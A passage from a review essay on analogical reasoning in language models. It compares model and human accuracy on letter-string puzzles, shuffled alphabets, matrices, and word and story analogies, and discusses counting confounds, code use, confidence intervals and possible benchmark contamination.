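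Lewis and Mitchell rewrote each correct story to remove this parallel. GPT-4 dropped from 31 correct answers out of 36 (86%) to 26 (72%), and people dropped from 78% to 70%, so people evidently use the sentence parallels too. GPT-4's drop was larger, but Lewis and Mitchell note that with only 18 stories, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Children, Greek letters and keyboard symbols

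Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which a person applies a principle to a new setting that resembles the old one, from far transfer, in which the two settings share only abstract relations. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) tested both with short letter-string puzzles. For example, if a b changes to a c, then g h changes to g i. Participants solved the same five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, in Greek letters (near transfer), and in a made-up sequence of keyboard symbols (far transfer).

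Stevenson and colleagues tested 42 children aged seven to nine from a Dutch Montessori school, 62 adults, and four models released in 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemma 2 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They posted the first version of the study in November 2024, but the journal did not publish it until 2026.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
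| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |

GPT-4o matched the adults on the familiar alphabet. Llama still outscored the children in Greek, so the models' problem with near transfer is modest. The models' accuracy dropped sharply on symbols, where the children led every model by about 20 points or more. Comparing raw accuracy would be misleading, because the children did worse than GPT-4o on familiar letters but equally well across all the alphabets.

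The procedure mostly favoured the models. Stevenson and colleagues tried five ways of wording the prompt and used the one that worked best. They gave the models a worked example that the people didn't get. They also kept the earlier puzzles in the prompt so that a model could carry over what it had worked out, which generally raised scores. (Gemma and Llama did better on symbols without the earlier puzzles, though the symbols remained hard for them.)

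Some of the models' wrong answers are defensible. If a b becomes a c c, then g h could become g c c under the literal rule "replace the last letter with c c". GPT-4o gave answers of this type 13% of the time, while adults and children never did. Marking them as correct would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 65% to 78%, still below the adults' 89%. The children's mistakes were often further from the correct answer than the models'. When asked what m m n n changes to if c d changes to b d, three children answered m m, while GPT-4o sometimes answered l m m n. The correct answer is l l n n.

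### Could the models just be bad at reading or counting?

In the Santa Fe Institute's *Large language models still lack general reasoning skills*, Mitchell summarizes her work with Lewis by saying that the models don't hold up "if you poke them more". That is a fair description, but whether it shows that the models lack analogical reasoning depends on what else the changes to the problems affected.

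GPT-3's trouble reading the new alphabet could explain much of its fall in accuracy. In Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks, GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 82% of the time when the pair included a letter that had moved. A successor puzzle takes at least two such steps, one to spot the relation in the source and one to apply it to the target. If the errors were independent, GPT-3 would get both steps right only about 67% of the time. A similar difficulty could explain GPT-3.5's errors on predecessor puzzles, since it named the previous letter correctly in 75% of such cases.

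GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter 97% of the time, yet it averaged 45% on the simple analogies, so trouble finding neighboring letters doesn't explain its errors. The evidence is equally clear for Claude 3.5. Stevenson and colleagues asked the models directly which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, while its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. Llama also did badly on the direct questions about symbols, so the fall in its analogy score is much weaker evidence that models depend on familiar material.

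These checks are limited because looking up one letter is easier than making several lookups in a row. Webb and colleagues argue that the models' real weakness is counting. That could explain some of the errors with larger intervals, since every model in Stevenson and colleagues' study did worse at two places before or after than at one. It explains the errors on predecessor puzzles less well, because the models could mostly identify the previous letter when asked but still got the analogy wrong.

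Stevenson and colleagues also tested each rule separately. The models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, but with symbols they had trouble finding the previous one or the one two places on. This matches GPT-3's success at removing repeated letters and the later models' success with symbol matrices. Models seem to transfer rules about sameness easily, but rules about order much less easily when the order is new.

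The same pattern casts doubt on one of the best results for the other side, GPT-3's success in applying "next" to cold, cool, warm and hot. GPT-3 did carry the idea from letters to words, but its training text would have included temperature words in order many times, along with the playing cards and coins used in similar items. It may have had a general idea of "next" that worked only on sequences it already knew. Petersen and colleagues interpret the alphabet results as partly a problem with re-representation, which means redescribing a situation so that it lines up with another. A failure to apply "next" to unfamiliar sequences would be an example.

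Trouble with counting can't explain the effect of moving the blank, because the matrices need no new alphabet and most need no arithmetic. Misreading the matrix doesn't explain it well either, at least for GPT-4, which found the blank in all nine positions of a simple test matrix. GPT-3.5 found it in only six. The most likely cause is the form of the task. A model can fill in a missing last cell by continuing the text, but when the blank is elsewhere, it has to work out the cell from text on both sides.

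I think the strongest single result in the critics' case is GPT-4's drop from 81% on the original matrices to 48% when the blank was moved, though it supports a limited conclusion. A model that had fully grasped the rule of a matrix could fill any cell, so GPT-4's score on the originals must depend partly on where the blank is. But 48% is still far better than guessing, because GPT-4 had to write the answers itself instead of choosing from options. These numbers fit Wu and colleagues' conclusion, that models have some general ability alongside procedures tied to the usual conditions, better than either "the models can reason by analogy" or "they can't".

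### Newer models: more accurate or more robust?

In the GPT series up to 2024, newer models were not reliably better at analogy problems. On simple letter strings, GPT-4 scored slightly below GPT-3, and GPT-3.5 scored far below both. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on problems with two or three generalizations, and more of its mistakes followed a sensible rule. On matrices, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored within a point of each other in every condition. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 versions from November 2023 and January 2024 on the matrices and stories, and neither beat the June 2023 version.

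The story results are the clearest example of accuracy improving without robustness improving. GPT-4 got 27 of 36 stories right in Webb and colleagues' test and 31 in Lewis and Mitchell's, but in both tests the number it got right differed by five between the two answer orders.

Stevenson and colleagues give more reason to expect progress. The newest and largest model from each company did best, and the gain from small models to large ones was especially big on symbols. But the better models did not all improve in the same way. Although GPT-4o was the most accurate in the Latin alphabet, it kept only 56% of that accuracy on symbols, while Claude 3.5 was less accurate in the Latin alphabet and kept 68%.

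No model in the letter and matrix tests had room to write out the new alphabet's order, or any other intermediate step, before it answered. Hodel and West limited GPT-3 to 20 tokens per answer, Stevenson and colleagues limited their models to 10, and Lewis and Mitchell told theirs to give only the answer to a matrix. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models to later work, and they agree with Webb and colleagues that a simple zero-shot prompt is the right way to test for analogy.

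## Letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet

GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly when critics shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues later found that GPT-4 did about as well as people on these puzzles when it could write and run code, and Long and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a reasoning model from 2026, solves nearly all of them. How much these results matter depends on why the earlier models failed, which the two sides still dispute.

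### One puzzle and six rules

The dispute centres on an alphabet that Hodel and West put in random order. Its first 13 letters are x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the 13 that follow them are a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

Only two neighbouring pairs, x y and o p, are still in their usual order. Suppose x y l k becomes x y l w, and the solver must change f z t n in the same way. In this alphabet w comes right after k, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the letter that follows it. The letter after n is j, so the answer is f z t j. A solver who mistakenly uses the ordinary alphabet will write f z t o, and one who takes the rule to be "replace the last letter with w" will write f z t w.

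That puzzle has an interval size of 1. With an interval size of 2, x y l k becomes x y l b and f z t n becomes f z t r.

The puzzles use the same six transformations as the ones in the ordinary alphabet. Here is a source for each, from the problem set that Webb and colleagues used:

| Transformation | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | x y l k → x y l k w | x y l k → x y l k b |
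| Successor | x y l k → x y l w | x y l k → x y l b |
| Predecessor | y l k w → x l k w | l k w b → x k w b |
| Remove a repeated letter | x y y l k w → x y l k w | x l l w f t → x l w f t |
| Fix the sequence | x y l g w → x y l k w | x l w g t → x l w f t |
| Sort | x k l y w → x y l k w | x f w l t → x l w f t |

In extend, successor and predecessor puzzles, the interval of two applies only to the new letter, and the rest of the string still runs in steps of one. In remove, fix and sort puzzles, the whole string runs in steps of two.

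This makes the extend puzzle awkward at interval 2. The letters x y l k are one step apart, but the added letter is two steps after k, and the solver has to copy that jump instead of continuing the string. Someone who continues f z t n one step at a time will add j, but the answer key has r.

The puzzles also draw on very few facts. This alphabet has 25 pairs of neighbouring letters, and a successor puzzle at interval 1 has only 22 possible answers, one for each run of four letters with another letter after it. A hundred such puzzles therefore test the same few moves several times each.

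### GPT-4 with and without code

Webb and colleagues posted their reply to the critics in April 2024, and *PNAS Nexus* published it in May 2025. They gave Hodel and West's alphabet to 99 people at interval 1 and to 97 others at interval 2. The participants came from an online recruitment site and earned $3. Each worked on six puzzles, one for each transformation.

They also tested the January 2024 version of GPT-4 in two main forms. Plain GPT-4 received 300 puzzles at each interval and was told to give only the answer. The second form, which could write and run Python code, received 60 puzzles at each interval. Its prompt contained only the alphabet and the puzzle, with no hint that letter positions mattered or that code might help.

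Plain GPT-4 got 21.7% right, far below people. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people, and the difference was not statistically detectable (P = 0.92). But it attempted only 120 puzzles that way, so its score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and a modest gap could have gone undetected.

In one reply, GPT-4 used code to look up letters, but decided what to look up and interpreted the results itself. In the puzzle, q a h v became q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote code to find each source letter's place in the shuffled alphabet, counting from 0. The places were 12, 13, 14 and 15 before the change, and 12, 13, 14 and 17 after it, so GPT-4 concluded that the last letter had moved up two places. It then wrote code to add two to the place of f, which is 6, and look up the letter at 8. That letter is t, so GPT-4 correctly answered k w b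 t.

The supplement to an earlier preprint by Webb and colleagues counts the code version's errors, which makes it possible to work out its score on each transformation:

| Transformation | Correct at interval 1 | Correct at interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Successor | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Predecessor | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
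| Fix the sequence | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sort | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

GPT-4 with code did very well on some rules and very badly on others. It never fixed a sequence the way the key required. Webb and colleagues report that people's scores followed a broadly similar pattern, except on the extend puzzles at interval 2, so fixing and sorting were presumably hard for people too.

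### Did counting fail, or analogy?

Webb and colleagues argue that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet test precise counting as well as analogical reasoning, because the solver must convert each letter into its position in the list. Language models are known to be bad at counting, so GPT-4 could have found the right relation and still failed by miscounting.

The code result supports this, and so does a separate test of counting. Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet, choosing pairs whose interval was between −2 and 2. GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random within that range.

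Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that these puzzles require counting. They say a solver doesn't need to know that b is the 6th letter and p the 21st, only to understand "next" and "previous" and apply them to the given order. They add that counting goes against the purpose of letter puzzles, since Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately excluded arithmetical facts, such as how many letters separate i from t. Lewis and Mitchell's own check also supports their position, as GPT-4 named the next letter in a shuffled alphabet every time.

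GPT-4 therefore looks very good at finding its way around a new alphabet in one test and very bad in the other, but the tests measure different skills. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and asked for its neighbour, while Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked how far apart they were. A puzzle requires something like both, because the solver sees k turn into w, has to recognise that they are neighbours, and then has to find the neighbour of n. If GPT-4 was weak at recognising neighbours, Lewis and Mitchell's check would have missed it. A wrong answer in Webb and colleagues' test doesn't prove that weakness either, since a person can see that k and w are side by side without putting a number on the distance.

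The scores by transformation are harder to reconcile with the counting argument. Once the letters are numbers, a computer can easily sort them, yet GPT-4 with code solved only 6 of 20 sorting puzzles. Counting can't have been the main obstacle in those puzzles, where GPT-4 often failed to conclude that the rule was sorting.

GPT-4 got nine of the ten extend puzzles at interval 2 wrong because it didn't run code to measure the interval in the source and wrongly treated it as 1. It ran the code on the one it got right. Webb and colleagues see this as more evidence that counting holds GPT-4 back. But GPT-4 could have measured the interval with code, and didn't because it defaulted to continuing the sequence with the next letter, which is much closer to what the critics accuse models of.

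Stevenson and colleagues give another reason to doubt that counting explains all of the models' errors. The hardest of their five puzzles, for people and for all four models, changes c d to b d and asks what happens to m m n n. Solving it requires finding only the previous letter, with no steps of two, and the models could usually name the previous letter when asked directly. Yet averaged over the three alphabets, GPT-4o got 39% right and Claude 3.5 got 20%, compared with 81% for adults and 38% for children. The doubled letters don't seem to be the main cause, because GPT-4o got 73% on another puzzle that required doubling. Stevenson and colleagues think that the models can't form a usable representation of a new alphabet on the spot, even when given the full list.

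Researchers also dispute whether the code version solved the intended problem at all. When GPT-4 turns letters into positions, x y l k → x y l w becomes 0 1 2 3 → 0 1 2 4, a very familiar pattern. Lewis and Mitchell point out that code helped most where familiar number patterns were useful. Webb and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them as familiar ones, and that this is what analogy is for. GPT-4 also made the translation without being told to.

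That's a good reply, and it rules out the view that GPT-4 can only handle puzzles that look like its training data. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could apply "next" directly to an order it had just been given, which the critics designed the shuffled alphabet to test. Webb and colleagues limit their claim to analogy and accept that models may rely on retrieval in other kinds of reasoning, such as logic.

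Counting probably explains a good part of GPT-4's trouble. The code version solved 19 of 20 successor puzzles, so it could find that rule easily once it had the letters' positions. But it never fixed a sequence as intended, and it assumed a step of one when it could have checked. Better counting would not solve those problems.

### Room to work

The original comparison had another weakness. Plain GPT-4 had to answer at once, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of reasoning before and after running anything, so some or all of its advantage could have come from the reasoning. There were also two smaller differences: the code version ran with more randomness in its output, and the researchers asked it again when it did not commit to an answer.

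The published reply adds two controls to address this. In one, GPT-4 could reason step by step but could not run code. It did better than when it gave only the answer (P = 0.004), but clearly worse than people and worse than GPT-4 with code. In the other, Webb and colleagues told the code version not to run code, and its score fell to 22.5%, almost the same as plain GPT-4's 21.7%. They conclude that running code caused the improvement.

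This mostly answers the objection, though the results of the controls are a little hard to reconcile. If reasoning in steps helped GPT-4, the code version should have beaten the answer-only version even when it couldn't use code, because it could still reason in words. It may have written out little reasoning in that case. The step-by-step control is therefore more informative, and it suggests that in early 2024 reasoning in words helped somewhat and code helped a lot more.

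### Wrong answers that follow a rule

A sorting puzzle can fit more than one rule. Suppose that x k l y w becomes x y l k w and the target is h r q a j. The answer key gives j r q a h, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet. But the source also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j.

Webb and colleagues report in their published reply that 38% of the errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule of this kind (the preprint gave 46%, or 23 of 50 errors). The figure for people was 39%, and they see this similarity as a sign that GPT-4 with code makes human-like mistakes.

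The comparison is loose. The 39% comes from Lewis and Mitchell, who used different alphabets and tested different people from the 196 in Webb and colleagues' own experiment. Lewis and Mitchell also drew wrong answers at random from each type of problem, while Webb and colleagues counted every error. The mix of problems matters because some transformations allow a second rule much more often than others. In the preprint's count, 22 of the 23 valid errors came from fix and sort puzzles. A different mix of errors could easily give a much higher or lower share, so a match to within a point is partly luck.

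Lewis and Mitchell looked more closely at the kinds of errors, though they tested GPT-4 without code. GPT-4's alternative rules were all literal, such as "replace the last letter with j", while people found more inventive ones. For example, when a sequence had a wrong letter, some people treated the correction as a shift of a certain number of places and shifted the matching letter in the target by the same number. About a third of GPT-4's errors applied a rule that the source contradicts, such as adding a letter where the source replaces one, compared with 15% of people's errors. However, 12.5% of people's errors had no visible connection to the puzzle, compared with 2.7% of GPT-4's.

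In the preprint's data, scoring these answers as correct would raise the score of GPT-4 with code from 70 out of 120 to 93, or 78%. People's scores would also rise.

### Five models from 2026

In 2026 Long and colleagues ran the same kind of test on five newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Each model got 1,200 puzzles at each setting, 100 for every combination of transformation and interval. They do not mention a code tool in their paper.

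| Model | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Weakest transformation at interval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% | Extend, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | Fix, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | Sort, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | Fix, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | Fix, 7% |

GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of these puzzles. At interval 1, it scored between 98% and 100% on every transformation. Its weakest result was 93%, on extend puzzles at interval 2, where GPT-4 with code got 1 of 10 right.

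The other models' averages don't show how much their accuracy varied by transformation. Qwen3.8-27B solved 3 of 100 fix puzzles at interval 2 and about 75% of the other puzzles. Kimi-K3 solved about 93% of puzzles other than fix puzzles. Fixing was also the weakest transformation for four of the five models at interval 1, and for GPT-5.4 it tied with predecessor at 98%.

These gaps partly help with the counting dispute. If steps of two were the main difficulty, scores should fall sharply from interval 1 to interval 2. GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy, but Qwen3.8-27B lost less than two points, so its main difficulty is something else.

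For fix puzzles, that may partly reflect a preference for a different rule. In one of Hodel and West's examples, x l w r t becomes x l w f t, and the solver must change t j p h g. The expected answer is t j q h g, because q restores the steps of two. A solver who replaces the fourth letter with f will write t j p f g. GPT-4 with code got all ten fix puzzles wrong at interval 2, but all its answers followed valid, less abstract rules like this one. Long and colleagues scored by exact match and didn't sort the errors by type, so Qwen's 3% could mean that it failed to understand the puzzles or that it consistently understood them in another way. GPT-5.4 almost always chose the expected rule.

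Long and colleagues compare the models with a human average of 51.5% at interval 2, taken from Webb and colleagues' study. Every model except GLM-5.3 scored higher, but that average is a low standard. The 97 people tested solved six puzzles each for a flat fee and did clearly worse than the group at interval 1, whereas Hodel and West's students did about as well at interval 2 with the shuffled alphabet as on the original puzzles. A model can also score above 51.5% while failing almost every puzzle of one type, as Qwen3.8-27B did.

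### What more effort buys

Long and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 at lower effort settings. At low effort, it solved 89.33% of the puzzles at interval 1, slightly below Kimi-K3. At high effort, it solved 99.17%, so its wrong answers fell from 64 to 5 out of 600. The average time per puzzle rose only from 9.1 to 11.4 seconds.

Across companies, though, taking more time didn't mean being more accurate. GLM-5.3 took the longest, at 63.8 seconds per puzzle, and was the least accurate. Long and colleagues warn that time also depends on the company's servers, so it is a poor measure of how much computation a model used.

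Their scores come with 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how far a percentage might be off because the test had a limited number of questions. For a score p on n questions, with z = 1.96, the interval has this centre and extends this far on each side:

- Centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- Distance on each side = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

GPT-5.4 gave 595 correct answers out of 600 (99.17%), so p = 0.99167 and n = 600. The centre of the 95% Wilson confidence interval is (0.99167 + 0.00320) ÷ 1.0064 = 0.9885. The square root in the formula is 0.00405, and multiplying it by 1.96 ÷ 1.0064 gives a half-width of 0.0079. The confidence interval is therefore about 98.1% to 99.6%. The same calculation for the 584 correct answers at interval 2 gives about 95.7% to 98.4%.

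The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable this close to 100%. For 599 correct answers out of 600, it gives an upper limit above 100%.

A narrow interval like this shows how well GPT-5.4 would probably do on more puzzles of the same kind in the same alphabet. It doesn't account for the possibility that this alphabet is unusually easy for GPT-5.4. Even for this alphabet, the interval is probably a little too narrow, because the formula assumes 600 independent questions and these puzzles repeat the same few moves.

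### From 21.7% to 98%

Plain GPT-4 got 21.7% of puzzles right in the 2024 experiments, and GPT-5.4 at high effort got 1,179 of 1,200 right, or 98%, in 2026. Models have surely improved at these puzzles, because no version of GPT-4 that Webb and colleagues tried came close to 98%, but the size of the improvement is much harder to interpret.

Long and colleagues didn't run GPT-4 or any other older model, so their study can't show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the testing conditions. Conditions clearly matter a lot, since the same model, GPT-4, rose from about 22% to about 58% when it could reason freely and run code, which is nearly half the distance to GPT-5.4's score. Plain GPT-4 had to answer immediately, while GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model and ran at its highest tested setting.

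A fair comparison over time would run both models on the same puzzles with answers only, with free reasoning, and with reasoning and code. If GPT-5.4 did well even when it had to answer at once, that would suggest a change in how it represents a new alphabet. If it did well only when it could reason first, the improvement would look more like a better way of keeping track, which is roughly what Webb and colleagues thought GPT-4 lacked. Long and colleagues' low-effort result suggests that reasoning may help, but it can't replace the answer-only test because low effort still allows some reasoning.

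The 2026 models also differ from one another almost as much as GPT-5.4 differs from plain GPT-4. At interval 2, GPT-5.4 scored 68 points higher than GLM-5.3, whose 29.5% is below the 50% that GPT-4 with code scored at that interval two years earlier. A newer model doesn't necessarily score well, at least at the default settings that Long and colleagues used for every model except GPT-5.4.

### Is the alphabet still unfamiliar?

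A shuffled alphabet is a useful test only if the model has not seen it before. Hodel and West published their code and data on GitHub, and Webb and colleagues later did the same with their problem sets. Webb and colleagues' release also includes GPT-4's complete replies, which contain worked solutions in this exact alphabet and give the position of each letter.

Webb and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 might have seen the puzzles in training. The version they used had training data up to December 2023, after Hodel and West's puzzles went online. So they made a second alphabet, beginning n h v b o p, and tested GPT-4 with code on it. Its scores were nearly identical to those on the first alphabet. They also tested an older version without code, whose training data ended in April 2023, before the puzzles were public, and it did about as well as the newer one. They concluded that leaked puzzles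 didn't explain their results, and for GPT-4 that seems right.

The same checks don't cover models trained later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* is dated 5 March 2026, nearly two years after Webb and colleagues posted their preprint. Long and colleagues say they used Webb and colleagues' benchmark with one fixed alphabet. Their paper doesn't print the alphabet, but they very likely used x y l k w b, because their number of puzzles matches the public set exactly, with 100 for each transformation at each interval.

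If the puzzles were in GPT-5.4's training data, the most likely harm is that the model may have learned the order of the shuffled alphabet, rather than memorised 1,200 answers. It would only have to learn 25 pairs of neighbouring letters. "w comes after k" would then be as familiar to it as "d comes after c", and the puzzles would no longer test whether it can pick up a new order from the prompt.

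Some of the evidence counts against contamination. GPT-5.4 made many more mistakes at low effort than at high effort, which is more consistent with working out the answers than with recalling them. The other four models are also from 2026, so their developers could have collected the same public files, but GLM-5.3 still did badly. However, companies choose and filter their training data differently, and extra reasoning could help a model use an alphabet order that it half remembers. So contamination is possible, but it probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5.4's lead.

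Newly made alphabets would easily settle the question. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, so a tester could give every puzzle its own alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell used 28 shuffled alphabets. Stevenson and colleagues invented a sequence of keyboard symbols, and also tried ordering the symbols by their computer character codes in case the models had trouble only because the order was arbitrary. This helped Claude and Gemma a little but did not change the main result. However, both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier that had no room to reason. Long and colleagues tested newer models that could reason, but on a single alphabet.

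They list other alphabets, and puzzles that combine several transformations, as future work. Combined puzzles may be more useful, because GPT-5.4 has almost no room left to improve on the simple ones. Lewis and Mitchell's participants solved only 26% of puzzles with three generalizations, so a model would have to do something most people find hard.

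## Word and story analogies, and finding an analogy without help

Letter puzzles involve only a few relations, such as next, previous, same and last, while words can be related in many more ways. A dog is a mammal, a pet, a relative of the wolf and an animal with four legs, and an analogy about dogs usually depends on just one of these facts. The solver has to decide which one matters before carrying anything over to the target. GPT-5.4's 98% score on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet is therefore weak evidence of this skill.

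Some word analogies have two equally defensible answers. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models completed "diary is to person as biography is to". People answered "author", because a person writes a diary, while models answered "subject", because a diary is about a person.

That problem was one of 846. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, completed all of them, and 390 people rated how well the completions kept the original relation. Five models scored higher than people. GPT-5-mini had the largest lead, only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models led mainly because people gave many poor, uncommon answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, the lead disappeared.

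Models also produced 217 completions that raters preferred to the best human one. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", raters preferred the models' "shock" to "chaos". But the models together gave 240 answers to each problem, while people gave about 31, so the models had many more chances to find a better word. On short word analogies, these models look about as good as a typical person and more consistent.

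### Turning words into symbols

*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) presents problems that pair words with strings of symbols. In one, horse, cat and dog each go with four asterisks, ant and bee with six exclamation marks, spider with eight and chicken with two. The solver must give the string for "human". The prompt never mentions legs or mammals, but the number of symbols is the number of legs and an asterisk marks a mammal, so the answer is two asterisks.

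They tested 194 Brown University students, mostly undergraduates, and seven models. The strongest three models were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 405B. Each student answered four questions from one version of the task and saw the correct answer after each. The models got the same information through prompts that included the earlier questions and the correct answers.

One experiment used relations between words. These are its most informative versions:

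| Version | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | square → C C C, rectangle → c c c, circle → C C, oval → ? | No significant difference between students and the top three models |
| Rows reordered | The same rows, starting with rectangle | Students unaffected, all three models worse |
| Symbols only | The same strings with no words | Students and GPT-4 about 90%, Claude 3 about 80%, Llama about 50% |
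| Unrelated words | banana → C C C, fireplace → c c c, bean → C C, plug → ? | Students about 15 points below their standard score, Claude 3 about 50 below, GPT-4 about 40 to 60 below |
| Several pairs | torso → V, shirt → V # V, head → M, hat → ?, plus unpaired items | Students and Claude 3 about 70%, GPT-4 and Llama about 35% |

The standard version separates older models from newer ones. Pythia-12B, a small open model, got nothing right, GPT-3 got about half right and Claude 2 about 60%. The tie between Claude 3 and the students is uncertain because only 18 students took this version. Claude 3's estimated odds of a right answer were a little over half the students', but the sample is too small to establish whether that difference is real.

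Claude 3's score on the version with several pairs is better evidence of analogy than its score on the standard problem. A solver can finish the standard problem without reading the words, by noticing that capitals alternate with small letters. With several pairs, that shortcut gives the right answer only about 25% of the time. To reach the correct answer, M # M, the solver has to see that a hat goes on a head as a shirt goes on a torso. Claude 3 did as well as the students on this version, but GPT-4 did worse.

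People did better than every model when the problems included unrelated words. Claude 3 could usually complete the pattern from the symbols alone, but it did far worse when unrelated words appeared beside them. The students saw that the words were useless and ignored them. Only 14 students took the two versions with unrelated words, but the gap was statistically significant. When only the last word was out of place, such as "lime" after three shapes, the students also struggled, scoring about 50 points lower than with symbols alone.

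The other experiment used properties of single words, as in the animal problem. Claude 3 did not differ significantly from the students on any of the experiment's four versions. GPT-4 beat the students when two categories decided the symbols (about 70% correct versus 40%), but got only 20% to 30% right when the solver had to match a number, such as the number of legs. GPT-4 also failed a simpler check on the number of characters, so Musker and colleagues attribute its low scores to poor counting, as Webb and colleagues did for the shuffled alphabet. Poor counting can't explain the trouble with unrelated words or reordered rows.

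These results support Webb and colleagues' view that a model trained mostly to predict text can acquire some ability to reason by analogy. They give less support to the original claim about GPT-3. Musker and colleagues think claims of human-level performance may have been premature and based on tasks that were too easy.

### Finding a source, and rejecting a bad one

All the problems so far supply the source, so the solver skips retrieval, the step of finding one. In ordinary life, a person can draw on everything they have learned or lived through. Petersen and colleagues say a model can draw on its training data and any database it can search. A useful source may share no words or objects with the target, so searching for similar words or objects often misses it.

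*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) describes the 1980 experiments with the tumour problem and the general's story. When the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone in one experiment solved the problem, and 76% in another gave a complete or partial solution. Without that instruction, few people used the story.

Those experiments offered only one useful story, so the solver never had to choose between sources. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam added that choice in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (*Strategy Science*, published online February 2026). They gave 199 business students and eight models two stories to read, then one of two business problems.

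In one story, a doctor treats a tumour with several weak beams from different angles. This story matches a problem about supplying a factory in a city, whose solution is to split the deliveries and have them converge. The other story, about dolphins, depends on survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from cases that lasted long enough to be counted. It matches a problem about a company's staff training. Half of the trials with models, and about half of those with students, included a hint that one of the stories could help, but did not identify which one.

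Afterwards, the solvers said whether they had used a story, and Sen and colleagues scored these claims for recall and precision. Recall is the share of cases in which a solver used the story that fitted. Precision is the share of claimed uses in which the story fitted.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no hint | 6% (tumour), 22% (dolphins) | 43% (tumour), 100% (dolphins) |
| Students, hint | 20% to 40% | 70% to 75% |
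| Models, no hint | Near zero, except Google's Gemma 3 | Near zero for most |
| Models, hint | Near 100%, except Mistral 7B | Up to about 90% for reasoning models, lower for most others |

The students missed most of the good analogies but rarely used a bad one. With a hint, the models almost never missed a good analogy but were more likely to use a bad one.

According to the study's abstract, models did not miss valid analogies, but this is true only after a hint. Without one, nearly all the models did as badly as the students. Similarly, GPT-3 went back to its old answer when the useful story was placed between two irrelevant ones. High recall after a hint is also easy to achieve. With two stories and two problems, a solver that claims to have used both stories every time gets 100% recall and 50% precision. The models may have taken the hint as an instruction to find an analogy, which is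 how Sen and colleagues explain the result.

Precision is therefore the more informative measure, and the three reasoning models (o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) came closest to people on it. They were also much better at solving the problems. With a hint, they usually solved 60% to 80%, and Grok 3 mini reached 100%. The students solved 9% of the factory problems and 37% of the training problems.

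This comparison is rough for several reasons. The students had six minutes and no special reason to try hard. GPT-5 graded the answers by looking for the steps of the expected causal argument, which may favour the long, explicit answers that models write. Its grades agreed with earlier human grading 82% of the time for students and up to 93% for models. The precision and recall figures also depend on solvers' own accounts of whether they had used a story, and a model can report using one when it did not.

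The types of mistakes also changed. An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025), tested only GPT-4 and found that its errors came mainly from surface resemblance, such as going from "targeted beams" to "targeted training". The reasoning models in the 2026 study more often built a plausible argument on the wrong structure. The argument was that because the doctor split one beam into several, the company should split one training programme into several for different departments. The analogy is coherent but misses the survivorship bias, and it is harder for a manager to catch than a match based on a shared word.

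### When the prompt contains no source

Even the solvers who got no hint had just read both stories, and the models still had them in the prompt. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead requires the solver to supply the source from general knowledge. Its 200 puzzles look like ARC puzzles, but each rule is based on something in the world. In one, teal cells are ice, red cells hot water and blue cells cold water. The ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the amount of cold water afterwards equals the ice and hot water combined. Someone who thinks of melting should find the rule much faster than someone who sees only coloured squares.

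| Solver | Counting small slips as correct | Exact answers only |
|---|---|---|
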